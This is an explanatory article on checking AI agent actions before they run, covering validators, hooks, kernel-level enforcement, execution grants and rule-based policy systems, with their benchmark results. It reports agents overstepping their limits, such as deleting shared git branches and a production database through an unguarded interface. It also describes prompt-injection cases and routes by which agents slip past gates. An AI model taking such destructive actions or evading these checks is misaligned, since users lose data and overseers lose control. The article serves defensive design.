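# Checking AI decisions before they take effect: technical validation and ethical review in real time

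## What it means to check an AI decision before it takes effect

AI systems increasingly take actions as well as answer questions. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, becomes an *agent* when developers connect it to software tools, which can let it delete files, send payments or change access rights. Other kinds of model place trades, adjust telecom networks and refuse loans. Checking an AI decision before it takes effect means placing a separate component between the system's output and its execution, where it can stop, change or delay the action.

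Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an account of the safeguards around its coding agent, describes a user asking the agent to "clean up old branches". In git, the tool most programmers use to track versions of their code, a branch is a separate line of work that can exist on a programmer's own machine, on a server the team shares, or on both. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, wrote a pattern to select some of them, and issued a command to delete them. In the incident behind the example, the branches were deleted. Anthropic now presents the command as one that should be blocked, because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the local copies.

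A *decision* is an output of an AI system that will change something in the world once it takes effect. The delete command is a decision, and so are a control command to a machine and a loan refusal. The *gate* is the point where the system holds a decision until an answer arrives. The *validator* is the component that examines the decision, and its answer is the *verdict*.

Validators usually return one of five verdicts. *Allow* would let the branch command run. *Block* would stop it, usually with a reason the agent can act on. *Modify* would change it, for instance by restricting the deletion to the user's own machine. *Delay* would hold it for a fixed time or until more information arrives. *Escalate* would pass it to a slower or more authoritative reviewer, in this case the user, since only the user knows what "old" was supposed to cover.

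Papers differ in the verdicts they use and what they call them. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026), an independent researcher's proposal that has not yet been adopted as a standard, has nearly the same five verdicts under other names. *Faramesh* (2026) uses only permit, defer and deny. *AgentTrust* (2026) includes a "warn" verdict that still lets the action run, so at a gate it is equivalent to "allow". Even a refusal may not be final. In *Think Before You Act* (2026), the system discards a flagged proposal and returns feedback to the agent, which may try again. After two such revisions of a proposed change, the next attempt goes through without any check.

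Checking actions before they take effect is a much older idea than language models. Industrial machines have interlocks, which cut the power to a press while its guard is open, and the field of functional safety deals with automatic protections of this kind. Computing has access control, which grants or refuses each request according to who makes it. Its strictest form is the reference monitor, a component that no request can bypass. In runtime verification, a field named after a 2001 workshop, a monitor follows a program as it runs and detects forbidden sequences of steps. These methods are harder to apply to AI agents, which choose their own steps towards loosely worded goals such as "clean up old branches", for which nobody has a formal specification. Errico gives the example of an agent that has permission to read customer records and to send email, and that leaks the records by combining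 the two, although each action passes an ordinary access check.

### How it differs from training, testing and monitoring

Training is another way to keep an AI system from doing harm. It changes what the model tends to propose across all its decisions, including those nobody thought to check. Training makes bad proposals rarer but doesn't eliminate them, and it cannot supply facts about the current case, such as who else is using a branch. Anthropic attributes the incidents in its log to the model being overeager to help and taking more initiative than the user intended.

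A gate acts on a model's output without changing the model, so it can reduce harm even when the model's mistake persists. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) studied agents that confess when falsely accused of error and over-correct by undoing correct work. In tests with two models, a gate on irreversible actions cut over-correction by about 72%, although the agents still made many of the false confessions.

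Testing before release measures how often a system fails on cases that the testers chose. IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, recommends such tests in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), followed by a gradual roll-out with continuous monitoring, because testers cannot anticipate every risk. A test score is also an average, so it can hide how erratic an agent is. In *Think Before You Act*, Claude Opus 4.6 solved only 39.5% of a set of phone-support tasks in all three attempts. With checks before its actions, it reached 80.7%. That increase somewhat overstates the effect of checking actions, since the set-up also gave the agent chances to revise, and one of the checks looked for agents that gave up too early. On airline-booking tasks, where the only check covered changes to records, consistency across three attempts rose for four of six models and fell for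 two.

Monitoring after deployment can reveal patterns that no single decision shows, such as a slow rise in refusals, but it can detect a deletion only after it has happened. Some wrong actions also produce no error. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, calls these silent failures. For example, if the contents of a file shift by one line before an agent replaces lines 40 to 52, the agent overwrites the wrong lines and reports success. In Althoubi's tests on real Python files, edits addressed by line number corrupted 99.1% of the files after a one-line shift, with no error message. A later test catches the damage only if it covers the corrupted region.

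A validator can block a bad action regardless of why the model chose it. Anthropic lists overeagerness, honest mistakes, hostile instructions hidden in a web page or file, and a model with its own goals as possible causes. But a validator can use only the information it receives. If it examines each decision separately, it will miss a leak that takes two steps, and it can't stop a decision that bypasses it.

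### Four questions about a decision

Validators differ in what they test for, and a decision can pass one kind of test while failing another badly.

One check is whether the decision is well formed. Althoubi built a validator for shell commands, the typed instructions that operate a computer. It tests whether the command parses, whether the program it names exists, and whether that program accepts the options given. It does not check whether the intended change is a good idea, so the branch deletion would pass.

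An action can be authorised in a narrow or a wide sense. In the narrow sense, the agent holds a credential that permits the action, as an agent working under a programmer's account usually does. In the wide sense, someone with the right to decide wanted the action. Anthropic's auto mode, which uses a model to check actions in place of the user's approval, applies the wide sense strictly. Anthropic says that auto mode treats whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A request to tidy up therefore does not authorise a batch deletion on a shared server.

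Whether a command is technically safe depends as much on the state of the system as on the text of the command. For example, one git command discards all uncommitted changes to tracked files, which is harmless when there are none but can destroy a day's work. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), the company's validator now receives the current state of the repository before it evaluates commands of this type.

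Whether a decision is acceptable to the people it affects needs a separate check, as an invented case shows. A bank's policy requires two years of unbroken salary payments, so its model refuses a loan to an applicant with a ten-month gap. The refusal is in the right format, the bank has authorised the model to decide loans of this size, and writing the refusal to the database harms no system. The refusal is also correct, because the policy requires it. Yet among applicants with the same income, debts and repayment record, the rule excludes 30% of women and 10% of men, because more of the women have taken parental leave.

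The woman's file doesn't show the disparity. To find it, a validator needs data on other applicants and the group each belongs to, and someone must already have decided which differences between groups the bank will tolerate. Checks of format, permission and technical safety use none of this. IMDA likewise lists biased or unfair actions as a separate risk from erroneous and unauthorised ones, with grants and hiring among its examples. Reviewing a decision for bias or unfairness is *ethical review*, and machine enforcement of fairness is one form of it.

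### Two ways for a validator to be wrong

A validator's *false negative rate* is the share of harmful decisions it lets through, and its *false positive rate* is the share of acceptable decisions it blocks. Althoubi tested the shell-command validator on 1,986 valid commands from a human-compiled collection and 7,944 deliberately broken ones, which stand in for harmful decisions. The validator caught 95.8% of the broken commands.

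| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken commands | about 7,610 | about 334 | 7,944 |
| Valid commands | 198 | 1,788 | 1,986 |

The validator missed 334 of 7,944 broken commands, a false negative rate of 4.2%, and blocked 198 of 1,986 valid ones, a false positive rate of 10.0%. All 198 wrongful blocks came from the test of command options, because the validator takes the permitted options from each program's help text, which is incomplete. Lowering one error rate usually raises the other. Removing the options test, for example, lowers the false positive rate to zero, but the validator then catches only half of the broken commands.

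The share of alarms that are real depends on how common bad decisions are, so it can't be worked out from these two rates alone. Four in five commands in this test were broken, far more than a useful agent would produce. If one in a hundred were broken, a validator with the same error rates checking 10,000 commands would stop about 96 of the 100 broken ones and about 990 good ones. That is about ten false alarms for every broken command stopped.

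An error rate also applies only to the question being tested. In this benchmark, the branch deletion would count as a valid command, so letting it through would count as a success.

### Why irreversible decisions come first

A reader who notices a chatbot's mistake can discard the answer with no lasting effect. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts this with agents' mistakes, which outlast the conversation, and notes that in longer tasks an early irreversible step can limit which corrections are possible later. The main argument for checking decisions before they take effect is that wrongly blocking one usually means a retry, while wrongly allowing one may destroy the database.

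Simple arithmetic shows when the trade is worth making. Let *p* be the share of decisions that are harmful, *L* the loss when a harmful one runs, *B* the cost of wrongly blocking a good one, and *C* the cost of running the check, with FNR and FPR for the two error rates. The check pays for itself when

*p* × (1 − FNR) × *L* > (1 − *p*) × FPR × *B* + *C*

With one harmful decision in a hundred, the error rates from the table and a negligible *C*, the loss *L* must exceed about ten times *B*. The loss from a mistyped command that produces an error message is well below that threshold, while the loss from deleting a production database, the live data on which a business runs, is many times above it. If someone can easily undo the action, *L* shrinks to the effort of undoing it, and the case for holding every such decision weakens.

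"Undo" needs a strict meaning for this to work. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026), a preprint from a small Singapore company, sets three conditions for exact restoration. A full record of the earlier state must exist, the person or agent acting must be able to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider may have seen, received or acted on the changed state. Deleting a branch fails the second condition if the user has to ask a colleague for a copy. A message to a customer fails the third once the customer reads it, even if backups exist.

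Waghmare and Sufi also drafted reversibility labels for 536 agent tools. Of the 203 tools they placed above the lowest of five classes, 115 were in the most severe class. These counts are uncertain, because when one of the two authors reviewed 148 of the labels, mostly by approving ratings an AI had proposed, only 75 matched the draft and 67 were higher.

For actions that meet such conditions, checking afterwards is an alternative. *GoEX* (2024) proposed that people judge the results of an agent's actions after execution, provided that the system can undo them or confine the damage. *Parallax* (2026) combines the two approaches. It saves a snapshot before any destructive step inside the system, and recommends human approval for irreversible actions outside it, which a snapshot cannot reverse. Dayos, an automation company whose own account appears in the IMDA framework, sorts its internal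 IT requests in a similar way. Its agent handles requests such as password resets with only the user's confirmation, and a reviewer samples the records every two weeks. An engineer must approve partly reversible changes before they run. The agent does not touch production deployments or security changes.

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), a machine-written incident summary, puts the outage at 30 hours. Abdelwahab gave the hosting company Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. While working on something unrelated, the agent found an access token on the user's machine and used it to send a delete command. The token was valid, so Railway's programming interface ran the deletion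 at once. Customers who deleted a database through Railway's web dashboard already had 48 hours to change their minds, but the agent sent its command to an older entry point that lacked this safeguard. Railway later recovered the data, as Tom's Hardware also reported, and on 1 May Railway (2026) announced that deletions through the interface would from then on wait 48 hours too. This gives every deletion a delay verdict, without assessing whether it is good or bad.

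## Where the check sits and how it is made unavoidable

At PocketOS, the safeguard existed, but the agent's delete command went through an entry point that lacked it. A validator can check only the decisions that reach its gate, so the gate's position determines which decisions the validator checks and how much information it has about each one.

### One tool call from proposal to log

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) gives the example of an agent that may spend up to $100 per payment and tries to charge $500. The paper uses it to explain the Open Agent Passport, a gate that Uchibeke's company, APort, develops. The model cannot move money by itself. It writes a structured request, a *tool call*, which names a payment tool and gives the amount and currency. The agent's *framework*, the ordinary software around the model, reads the request and carries it out.

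Before running the tool, the framework calls a *hook*, a point where other code can interrupt it. The hook is the gate that holds the call while the validator examines the request together with the agent's "passport", a digitally signed record of the agent's identity, the kinds of action it may take and its spending limits. For some decisions the validator also needs the current state of the system, such as whether a repository has uncommitted changes.

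The validator then applies its conditions in order. It blocks the call if the passport is no longer active, if payments are not among the permitted actions, or if no policy for payments exists. Blocking for lack of a policy is an example of *failing closed*, which means that nothing runs when the validator has no basis for a verdict. Next it compares the amount with the limit. Since $500 exceeds $100, it returns a block verdict with a reason that the framework can explain to the user, and the payment tool never starts. If the amount had been within the limit, the validator would have returned an allow verdict and the framework would have run the tool.

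The validator also signs a record of the agent, the call, the verdict and the time, and adds it to a log. An allowed payment can still fail at the bank, so an auditor also needs the tool's own result.

### The reference monitor

The standard for judging such a gate comes from Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, the report of a panel that studied for the US Air Force how people with different security clearances could share one computer. The report concentrated on users who have legitimate access and write programs to take control of the machine. An agent that runs code under its owner's account has much the same opportunities, whether or not anyone intends harm.

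The panel proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The mechanism must be tamper-proof, always invoked, and "small enough to be subject to analysis and tests" that can be shown to be complete.

If users can alter the mechanism, it protects nothing. If some programs may skip the check, those programs become part of the security mechanism and must meet the same standard. Unless people can examine the whole mechanism, they have no grounds for believing that it works in every case. Anderson notes that a system's security is still unknown even after a team of hired testers fails to break into it.

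The HIS 635, a commercial computer of the time, failed on all three counts. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but the program had to call the operating system to read or write data, and most of the operating system ran with that confinement switched off. The check was therefore not always invoked. Treating the operating system as part of the check did not help, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to verify and testers had broken into it several times.

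### In the prompt, the framework or the network

Many developers put their rules in the prompt, the text that a model reads before it acts. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined the instruction files of 64 popular software projects and found that 64% of the 2,116 statements in them required, forbade or set conditions on something the agent does. A rule in the prompt is easy to write, and the model can interpret it in light of the task. But no separate component enforces it, so it meets none of Anderson's requirements. The model may overlook the rule or follow a hostile instruction instead.

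APort tested this in a public contest where people tried to talk a banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. Under a permissive policy, which left the model as the main obstacle, 74.6% of 788 attempts succeeded. Under the strictest policy, enforced at a framework hook, none of 879 did. That policy listed no permitted actions and set a spending limit of zero, so the result shows that persuading the model has no effect on the gate, but not how well a policy that permits some transfers would separate good ones from bad.

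A framework hook receives the tool's name and arguments, so it can apply rules about amounts and recipients. The validator behind it can also be small. Uchibeke typically uses three to eight simple comparisons per policy. The weakness is that the hook works only if the framework calls it. Uchibeke assumes it always does, and by Anderson's reasoning this makes the framework part of the mechanism that someone has to verify. An agent that can edit the framework's configuration may be able to switch the hook off. Even an intact hook covers only the call itself, so if it approves a command to run a script, it cannot control what the script does next.

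A network gateway checks requests that leave the machine, whichever program sends them. ceLLMate, a system for agents that operate a web browser, uses one. Rashidi (2026) explains in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* that any lasting change to a website must eventually reach the site's servers as a request, whatever the agent clicked to make it. But the gateway receives addresses and data fields, and someone has to work out which of them mean "delete this account". ceLLMate uses a map of each site for this and refuses requests by default. Uchibeke reports that it blocked all 12 simulated attacks in its test, though that is a small number.

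The gateway cannot stop a deletion on the agent's own machine, and the agent can bypass it through any other route to the network. A service can avoid the second problem by placing the gate where it receives requests, as Railway did with its 48-hour delay, but it must then cover every way a request can arrive.

### In the operating system

ActPlane, a system built by Zheng and colleagues, runs its checks inside the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Programs need the kernel to open a file, start another program or connect to a network, so checking these operations there also covers programs that the agent starts indirectly.

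One ActPlane rule stops a `git commit`, which records changes to code, unless the tests have passed since the last edit. Depending on the rule, ActPlane can refuse an operation before it happens, terminate the program just afterwards, or only send the agent a message. Only a refusal is strictly a block, because termination may come too late if the operation is irreversible. When an AI agent translated 607 policies from real projects into ActPlane rules, 66% of the resulting clauses only sent a message, 29% refused the operation and 5% terminated the program.

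ActPlane comes closer to Anderson's requirements than a hook does. A privileged process loads the main rules before the agent starts. The agent can add restrictions for itself afterwards but cannot remove the inherited ones. The enforcement engine has about 1,800 lines of code, few enough for a reviewer to read, but it depends on the far larger Linux kernel being sound.

Zheng and colleagues tested the system on 190 simulated coding sessions, five for each of 38 rules. The agent followed the rule in 76 sessions and broke it in 114. A third of the violations were direct tool calls. In another third, the agent wrote a script and ran it, and in the rest, the forbidden action was inside a file that looked harmless. A violation counted as resolved if a language model judged that the agent had returned to compliance within five further steps.

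ActPlane resolved 86 of the 114 violations. Three validators that work on tool calls each resolved between 38 and 44: a language model that judges each call, a pattern matcher, and FIDES, which tracks data flow between tools. ActPlane therefore resolved 2.0 to 2.3 times as many as these validators. The published range extends to 3.2 times because it includes a comparison with ActPlane's own engine, which resolved 27 when it refused actions without explaining why.

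The full system detected 77.2% of violations and the version that didn't explain its refusals detected 75.4%, while the validators on tool calls detected 34 to 40%. Moving the check into the kernel roughly doubled detection. Explaining each refusal made little difference to detection but led the agents to comply.

All the systems performed about equally on direct tool calls, but the tool-call validators detected almost nothing when actions were indirect, because the command they examined looked harmless. ActPlane's advantage therefore depends on the mix of cases. Two-thirds of the violations in this benchmark, which ActPlane's designers built, were indirect, so a team whose agents rarely run scripts would probably gain less. ActPlane also interfered wrongly in 18 of the 76 compliant sessions, nearly always because a rule was too broad, compared with 24 to 28 for the tool-call validators.

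Checks in the kernel miss some unsafe actions too. In a separate test of 361 office and personal-assistant tasks, agents behaved unsafely in 106 when nothing restrained them, and ActPlane stopped 78 of those. The other 28 involved harmful chat messages, harmful text inside files, or changes within a separate service such as a database. The kernel also can't distinguish a $50 payment from a $500 one, because both appear only as network connections.

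| Location of the gate | A $500 charge over a $100 limit | A commit inside a script | How the gate fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Depends on the model | Depends on the model | The model ignores the rule |
| Framework hook | Can block it, since the amount is in the arguments | Misses it unless the validator inspects the script | The framework does not call the hook |
| Network gateway | Can block it if it can interpret the request | Misses it, since a commit stays on the machine | The agent has another route out |
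| Operating system | Cannot tell the amount | Can block it | Another program does the same job under a different name |

Because the hook and the kernel miss different things, Uchibeke recommends using a hook for business rules and a *sandbox*, an enclosed environment that limits which files and networks the agent can reach. This is sensible, but the sandbox's added benefit is hard to quantify. In a survey of 39 papers, Rashidi found that researchers almost never compare isolation with access control on a shared benchmark.

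### When something changes after the verdict

A verdict applies to the situation the validator examined, which may change before the action runs. For example, a validator might allow a branch to be deleted because all the work on it also exists elsewhere. If a colleague adds new work to the branch before the command runs, the command destroys that work. The action can change too. If another program rewrites a script after a validator has approved the command to run it, the same command runs different code. Security researchers call this weakness *time-of-check to time-of-use*. The gap between check and action may last milliseconds with an automatic validator, or hours when a person must give the verdict.

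Rashidi describes a flaw of this kind in Anthropic's Claude Code. When a user opened a project, a dialog asked whether to trust its files, but versions before 1.0.111 could run code from the project before the user answered. Anthropic has since fixed the flaw.

Agents also create such gaps when they read something in one tool call and act on it in a later one. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes having a language model check every ordered pair of an agent's tools and label the pairs where the information could go stale between calls. When the agent is about to use a labelled pair, the system substitutes a single tool that does both steps. This removes the agent's thinking time between the calls, which can be several seconds. If the combined tool still reads before it writes, a smaller gap remains in which another program can act.

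Checking again just before the action has the same defect, since something can change after the second check. The check and the effect must be one indivisible step. ActPlane's refusals achieve this for a single operation, because the kernel itself allows or blocks the operation. A payment involves several systems, so it needs a different arrangement.

### Permission for one exact action

*From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a proposal from a Chinese security company, separates the verdict on an action from permission to carry it out. An allow verdict only lets the system issue an *execution grant*, which authorises one exact action, once, within a fixed period.

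In their example, a company's treasury department requests a transfer of up to 10,000 USDC, a digital currency tied to the dollar, to a recipient called Alice. The agent proposes sending 7,500 USDC from a named account to Alice, on a named network, with a maximum fee. The proposal must leave no details to be decided later. The validator confirms that Alice is on the approved list, that the account holds enough money and that the required people have approved. The system then computes a cryptographic fingerprint of the proposal, a short code that changes if any detail changes, and ties the grant to that fingerprint.

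Write *x* for the approved action, *x′* for the action that someone now tries to run, and *t* for the current time. The grant works only if

fingerprint(*x′*) = fingerprint(*x*), *t*<sub>start</sub> ≤ *t* ≤ *t*<sub>end</sub>, and the grant is unused and unrevoked.

The policy versions, the evidence and the recorded state of the account must also match those used to reach the verdict. If someone replaces Alice with Bob, the fingerprints differ and the transfer fails. The transfer also fails if the approval has expired. When every condition holds, the system marks the grant as used and makes the transfer in one indivisible step, so nothing can happen between the two and no one can use the grant twice.

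Wu and colleagues tested a small implementation by sending 32 simultaneous requests to use one grant. In each of 100 trials, exactly one request succeeded. In another 100 trials, one request tried to use a grant while another revoked it, and no transfer followed a revocation. These tests used simulated transfers and kept all the records in one program's memory, where a lock can enforce the single step. With a real bank, the bank's own system would have to take part.

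The strict matching can also void a grant unnecessarily. In the example, the recorded state includes a version number for the account's ledger. On a busy account, an unrelated payment could change that number and void the grant, forcing a new check. A designer can avoid this by recording fewer details, but must then be sure that the omitted ones don't matter.

A grant does not make the gate unavoidable by itself, either. Wu and colleagues state that their scheme cannot guarantee that every route to an action requires a grant. At PocketOS, requiring a grant would have stopped the agent only if Railway's interface had rejected commands without one. In practice, the gate has to hold the credentials instead of the agent.

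### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Even a gate that covers every call can fail if it checks each one separately. Uchibeke's sample passport allows payments of up to $5,000 each and $25,000 a day. Six payments of $4,900 in one day would each pass the per-payment limit but total $29,400. To block the sixth, the gate needs a record of the other five. Uchibeke acknowledges that the Open Agent Passport evaluates each call independently and is vulnerable to this kind of splitting. A draft of the next version keeps running totals for each agent. Those totals would still miss payments split between two agents with the same owner, so the gate also needs a rule for whose payments to add together.

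Other rules depend on order. To enforce "run the tests before committing", a gate must record when the tests last passed and whether anyone has edited the code since. Of the 1,361 policies that Zheng and colleagues collected, 16% required information about earlier events, and 81% of the projects had at least one such policy.

To stop the leak that Errico describes, in which an agent reads customer records and then sends an email, the gate needs a history of where data has been. ActPlane tracks this history with labels. A process that reads a password file acquires a label and passes it on to the files it writes and the programs it starts. A rule can then stop any labelled process from connecting to an outside address. The labels hold the part of the history that the rules need, so the gate doesn't have to search a full log at every step. In a long session, however, labels can spread so widely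 that the gate starts to refuse harmless actions.

The gap between check and use also affects stored history. Suppose an agent has spent $20,000 of its $25,000 limit and requests two payments of $4,000 at the same moment. If the gate checks both against the old total, each appears to bring spending to $24,000, so both go through and the agent's spending reaches $28,000. To prevent this, the gate must check the total and reserve the money in a single step, then release the money if the payment fails.

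## Rule-based validators

A rule-based validator checks each request against explicit rules and always returns the same verdict for the same request in the same state. People can therefore predict its verdicts by reading the rules.

Each rule has three parts. The *trigger* is the event that makes the validator check the rule, such as a call to a payment tool. The *condition* is a test of the call's arguments, stored information, or both. The *verdict* is what the validator returns if the condition holds.

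Take an invented agent that pays a small firm's suppliers. Its policy has one trigger, any call to the payment tool, and three conditions:

- Block if the amount is zero or less, or above $500.
- Block if the payee's bank account is not on the approved list.
- Block if the amount plus everything paid since midnight exceeds $1,000.

If none of these holds, the validator allows the payment. One day the agent makes three requests.

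| Time | Request | Within $500 | Approved payee | Day's total if paid | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:10 | $400 to the paper supplier | Yes | Yes | $400 | Allow |
| 11:30 | $450 to the courier | Yes | Yes | $850 | Allow |
| 15:45 | $300 to the paper supplier | Yes | Yes | $1,150 | Block |

The validator blocks the smallest of the three requests, which is for a payment to a supplier the firm paid that morning. It does so only because of the payments made earlier that day, so it will allow the same request if the agent repeats it the next morning.

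A rule-based validator checks only what its rules specify, so small omissions matter. Uchibeke's sample refund policy blocks any amount above a limit but sets no minimum. It would therefore allow a refund of minus $5,000, which some payment systems might treat as a charge. The policy does require every request to state a currency, which it checks against a list. Without that check, a limit of 500 could mean 500 dollars or 500 yen.

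### Conditions on a single call

The simplest conditions compare a number with a range or a text with a pattern. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) describes a gate that relies heavily on patterns. The gate extracts the text from a tool call, down to 32 levels of nesting, and compares it with 22 patterns in seven categories. It flags any call nested more deeply than that as suspicious. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise customer feedback, and an instruction hidden in the feedback leads the agent to write a database query with an attached command that deletes the audit log. The gate has a pattern for attached commands of this sort.

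Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test suite and wrongly stopped 6 of 500 harmless calls, a false positive rate of 1.2%. All six were database queries containing "or", as a search for customers in France or Spain might. Attackers use "or" to add a condition that is always true, which makes the query return every record.

The perfect score is weak evidence because Yuan and colleagues assembled the 48 attacks from documented techniques, the same kind of material that the patterns describe, and one category contains only two attacks. Even if the suite were a random sample of real attacks, detecting all 48 would be compatible with a false negative rate of about 6%. They warn that new variants may get through. Their list of database patterns also doesn't include a plain command to delete a table, which is all that an overeager agent would need to write, so a separate policy has to cover that case.

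Patterns describe known bad calls. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, start from the calls that a task needs and block the rest. A Progent rule names a tool, states whether it allows or forbids the call, and lists conditions on the arguments. The first two conditions of the payment policy would fit into one rule:

`allow pay when amount > 0 and amount <= 500 and payee in approved_list`

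Progent applies forbid rules before allow rules, so it blocks a call that matches both. It also blocks any call that matches no rule. Each rule can specify whether Progent responds to a block by ending the run, asking the user, or returning an error message so that the agent can try something else.

A single policy for every task would have to be very permissive, because the agent may need to send email for one task and not for another. Progent therefore has a language model draft a policy from the user's request and propose changes as the agent gathers more information. This creates a new risk that an instruction hidden in an email could cause that model to permit more than the user wants.

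To contain the risk, Progent compares the old policy *P* with the proposed policy *P′*. Write *A(P)* for the set of calls that *P* allows. Progent applies the change automatically only if

*A(P′)* ⊆ *A(P)*

which means that the new policy allows nothing the old one blocked. A solver, a program that determines whether any values can satisfy a set of logical conditions, searches for a counterexample. If the change lowers the payment limit from $500 to $300, the solver finds none, and the new limit takes effect. If the change adds a payee, a payment to that payee is a counterexample, and the change needs approval. The comparison is possible because the rule language is so limited.

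On AgentDojo, a benchmark that hides hostile instructions in material such as emails and web pages, Progent reduced the share of successful attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. The approval step contributed nothing to this result, because Shi and colleagues simulated a careless user who accepted every expansion. Most of the protection came from the first policy, which the model wrote before it had read anything hostile and which reduced the rate to 2.5% on its own.

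*Progent* does not aim to stop attacks that need only calls the task already permits, such as tricking a shopping agent into favouring one product, or attacks that work through the agent's text replies. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) adds that the guarantees depend on a correct and complete policy, and that writing one is error-prone. A solver can show that one policy is stricter than another, but not that either matches what the user wanted.

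Progent's rules also refer only to the current call, so they cannot express the $1,000 daily total directly. The model could lower the limit after each payment, and Progent would apply the change automatically, but enforcing the total would then depend on the model's arithmetic.

Wang, Poskitt and Sun's *AgentSpec* (2025) is more flexible. Each rule has a trigger, one or more tests called predicates, and an action to take if the tests succeed. Predicates are ordinary program code, which users write themselves or have a language model generate, so a predicate could look up the day's payments and add them together. But a solver cannot in general compare two pieces of arbitrary code, so people have to review and test each predicate. *AgentSpec* also turns safety rules into constraints for the motion planner of Apollo, a self-driving system.

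### Conditions on what happened before

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes PCAS, a system whose rules can refer to the events that led to an action. PCAS records every message, tool call and result as a point in a graph, with an arrow from each event to the events that depend on it. When an agent proposes an action, PCAS follows the arrows backwards to find everything that led to it, including events in other agents.

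The rules are written in a language based on Datalog, which derives new facts from known ones. Two rules are enough to trace indirect influence: an event depends on another if an arrow joins them, and it also depends on whatever that other event depends on. Datalog applies the second rule repeatedly until it finds nothing new. Unlike general-purpose code, it is guaranteed to finish, and its running time is guaranteed to grow at a manageable rate with the size of the history.

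One PCAS policy blocks an email to an outside address if the agent has read both an untrusted file and a sensitive one. Palumbo and colleagues tested it on an assistant that reads a file about an outside company, where hidden text claims that executives have authorised an audit and tells the agent to send secret merger plans to an outside address. With only a written warning in its prompt, GPT-4.1-mini sent the plans in all five trials. When the policy was enforced, it never sent them and still completed a legitimate task, emailing a report summary to a colleague, every time. The test used a single attack text and a small model, so it shows how the policy works more than how much protection it gives.

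PCAS's main result is that it raised policy compliance from 48% to 93% on six customer-service tasks, three for an airline and three for a shop. Three models attempted each task five times. When the prompt contained the company's policy, 43 of the 90 attempts passed. When the prompt omitted the policy and PCAS enforced it, 84 passed.

Palumbo and colleagues chose each task because it tends to provoke a particular violation, so the 48% does not indicate how often agents break rules in ordinary work. Two of the tasks account for 28 of the 41 additional passes. In both, a customer wants to cancel a flight for a reason the airline doesn't accept, and either rewords the reason or keeps insisting. The models relying on the prompt passed 2 of 30 attempts, and with PCAS they passed all 30. It is simple to write a rule that blocks the cancellation if the reason is, for example, an accidental booking.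 Extracting the reason from the conversation is harder, and the rule can be no more reliable than the helper function that does this.

The percentages also measure whether the agent completed the task, and an agent can obey every rule and still fail. All six failures under PCAS were of this type, and all involved GPT-5.2. On a flight-booking task, its passes fell from four to two out of five attempts because it chose the wrong payment method or left out a passenger. Palumbo and colleagues attribute these errors to the model's reasoning. Five attempts are too few to tell whether removing the written policy from the prompt also contributed.

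PCAS guarantees that no action that violates the policy will run, provided that every action passes through the gate and the record of events is complete. According to a later version of the paper, which renames the system FORGE, the validator may evaluate an action using an incomplete history if a program starts several tasks at once and the system does not capture the messages they produce.

Under the paper's formal definition, a verdict depends only on the events that led to the action. Payments the agent made in an unrelated conversation would therefore not count towards the payment policy's daily total unless the designer linked them. The language also has no built-in notion of time, so anyone writing a daily limit has to compare timestamps explicitly.

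| Design | What a condition can refer to | Can it enforce the $1,000 daily total? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range check or text pattern | Values and text in one call | No | Misses new variants and stops harmless look-alikes |
| Progent | Tool name and arguments of one call | Only if the model lowers the limit after each payment | Needs a suitable policy for each task |
| AgentSpec | Whatever the predicate's code can compute | Yes, if the code can read earlier payments | People must check the code |
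| PCAS | The call, the caller's role and the events behind the call | Yes, if the history links the payments | Depends on a complete record |

### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

Rule-based validators cannot enforce some policies, whatever rule language they use. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) analyses monitors that watch a program's steps and halt it when the next step would break the policy. Such a monitor can base its decision on what has happened so far but not on what the program would do later. The paper shows that these monitors can enforce only *safety properties*, which require that nothing bad ever happens. A run that violates a safety property does so at a definite step, and no later step can repair the violation. The daily limit is a safety property because the violation occurs with the payment that takes the total above $1,000.

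A *liveness property* requires that something good eventually happens, for example that the agent pays every approved invoice. However long an invoice has been waiting, the agent might still pay it, so the monitor can never declare a violation. Halting the agent would only ensure that the invoice stays unpaid. An agent that does nothing satisfies the whole payment policy, and the monitor cannot make it useful by issuing block verdicts.

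Adding a 30-day deadline to the rule "Pay every approved invoice" makes it a safety property, because a violation then occurs at a definite moment. But a monitor that can only halt the agent still cannot enforce the rule, because it cannot make the payment.

Secrecy is hard to enforce for a different reason. An email reveals a secret if the agent would have written something different had the secret been different. Checking this requires comparing several possible runs, but a monitor observes only one. Designers therefore enforce a stricter safety property instead. For example, PCAS's email rule blocks every outside email after the agent has read both kinds of file, including emails that reveal nothing.

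Monitors that can suppress or insert steps, which *Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies, can enforce more rules than monitors that can only halt the agent. Suppose every payment must have a matching entry in the firm's accounts. A monitor that can only halt the agent could require the entry to come first, but if the agent then fails to pay, the accounts contain a payment that never took place. An editing monitor can hold the first step until the agent proposes the second, then release both. If the agent never proposes the second, the monitor doesn't release the first, and the accounts remain correct.

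Holding an action back works only while the agent can continue without that action's result. If the account entry must include the bank's confirmation number, the agent cannot write the entry until the payment has gone through, and the monitor would have to add the entry itself afterwards. A monitor that inserts steps does part of the agent's job, and its designer must know the correct step in advance.

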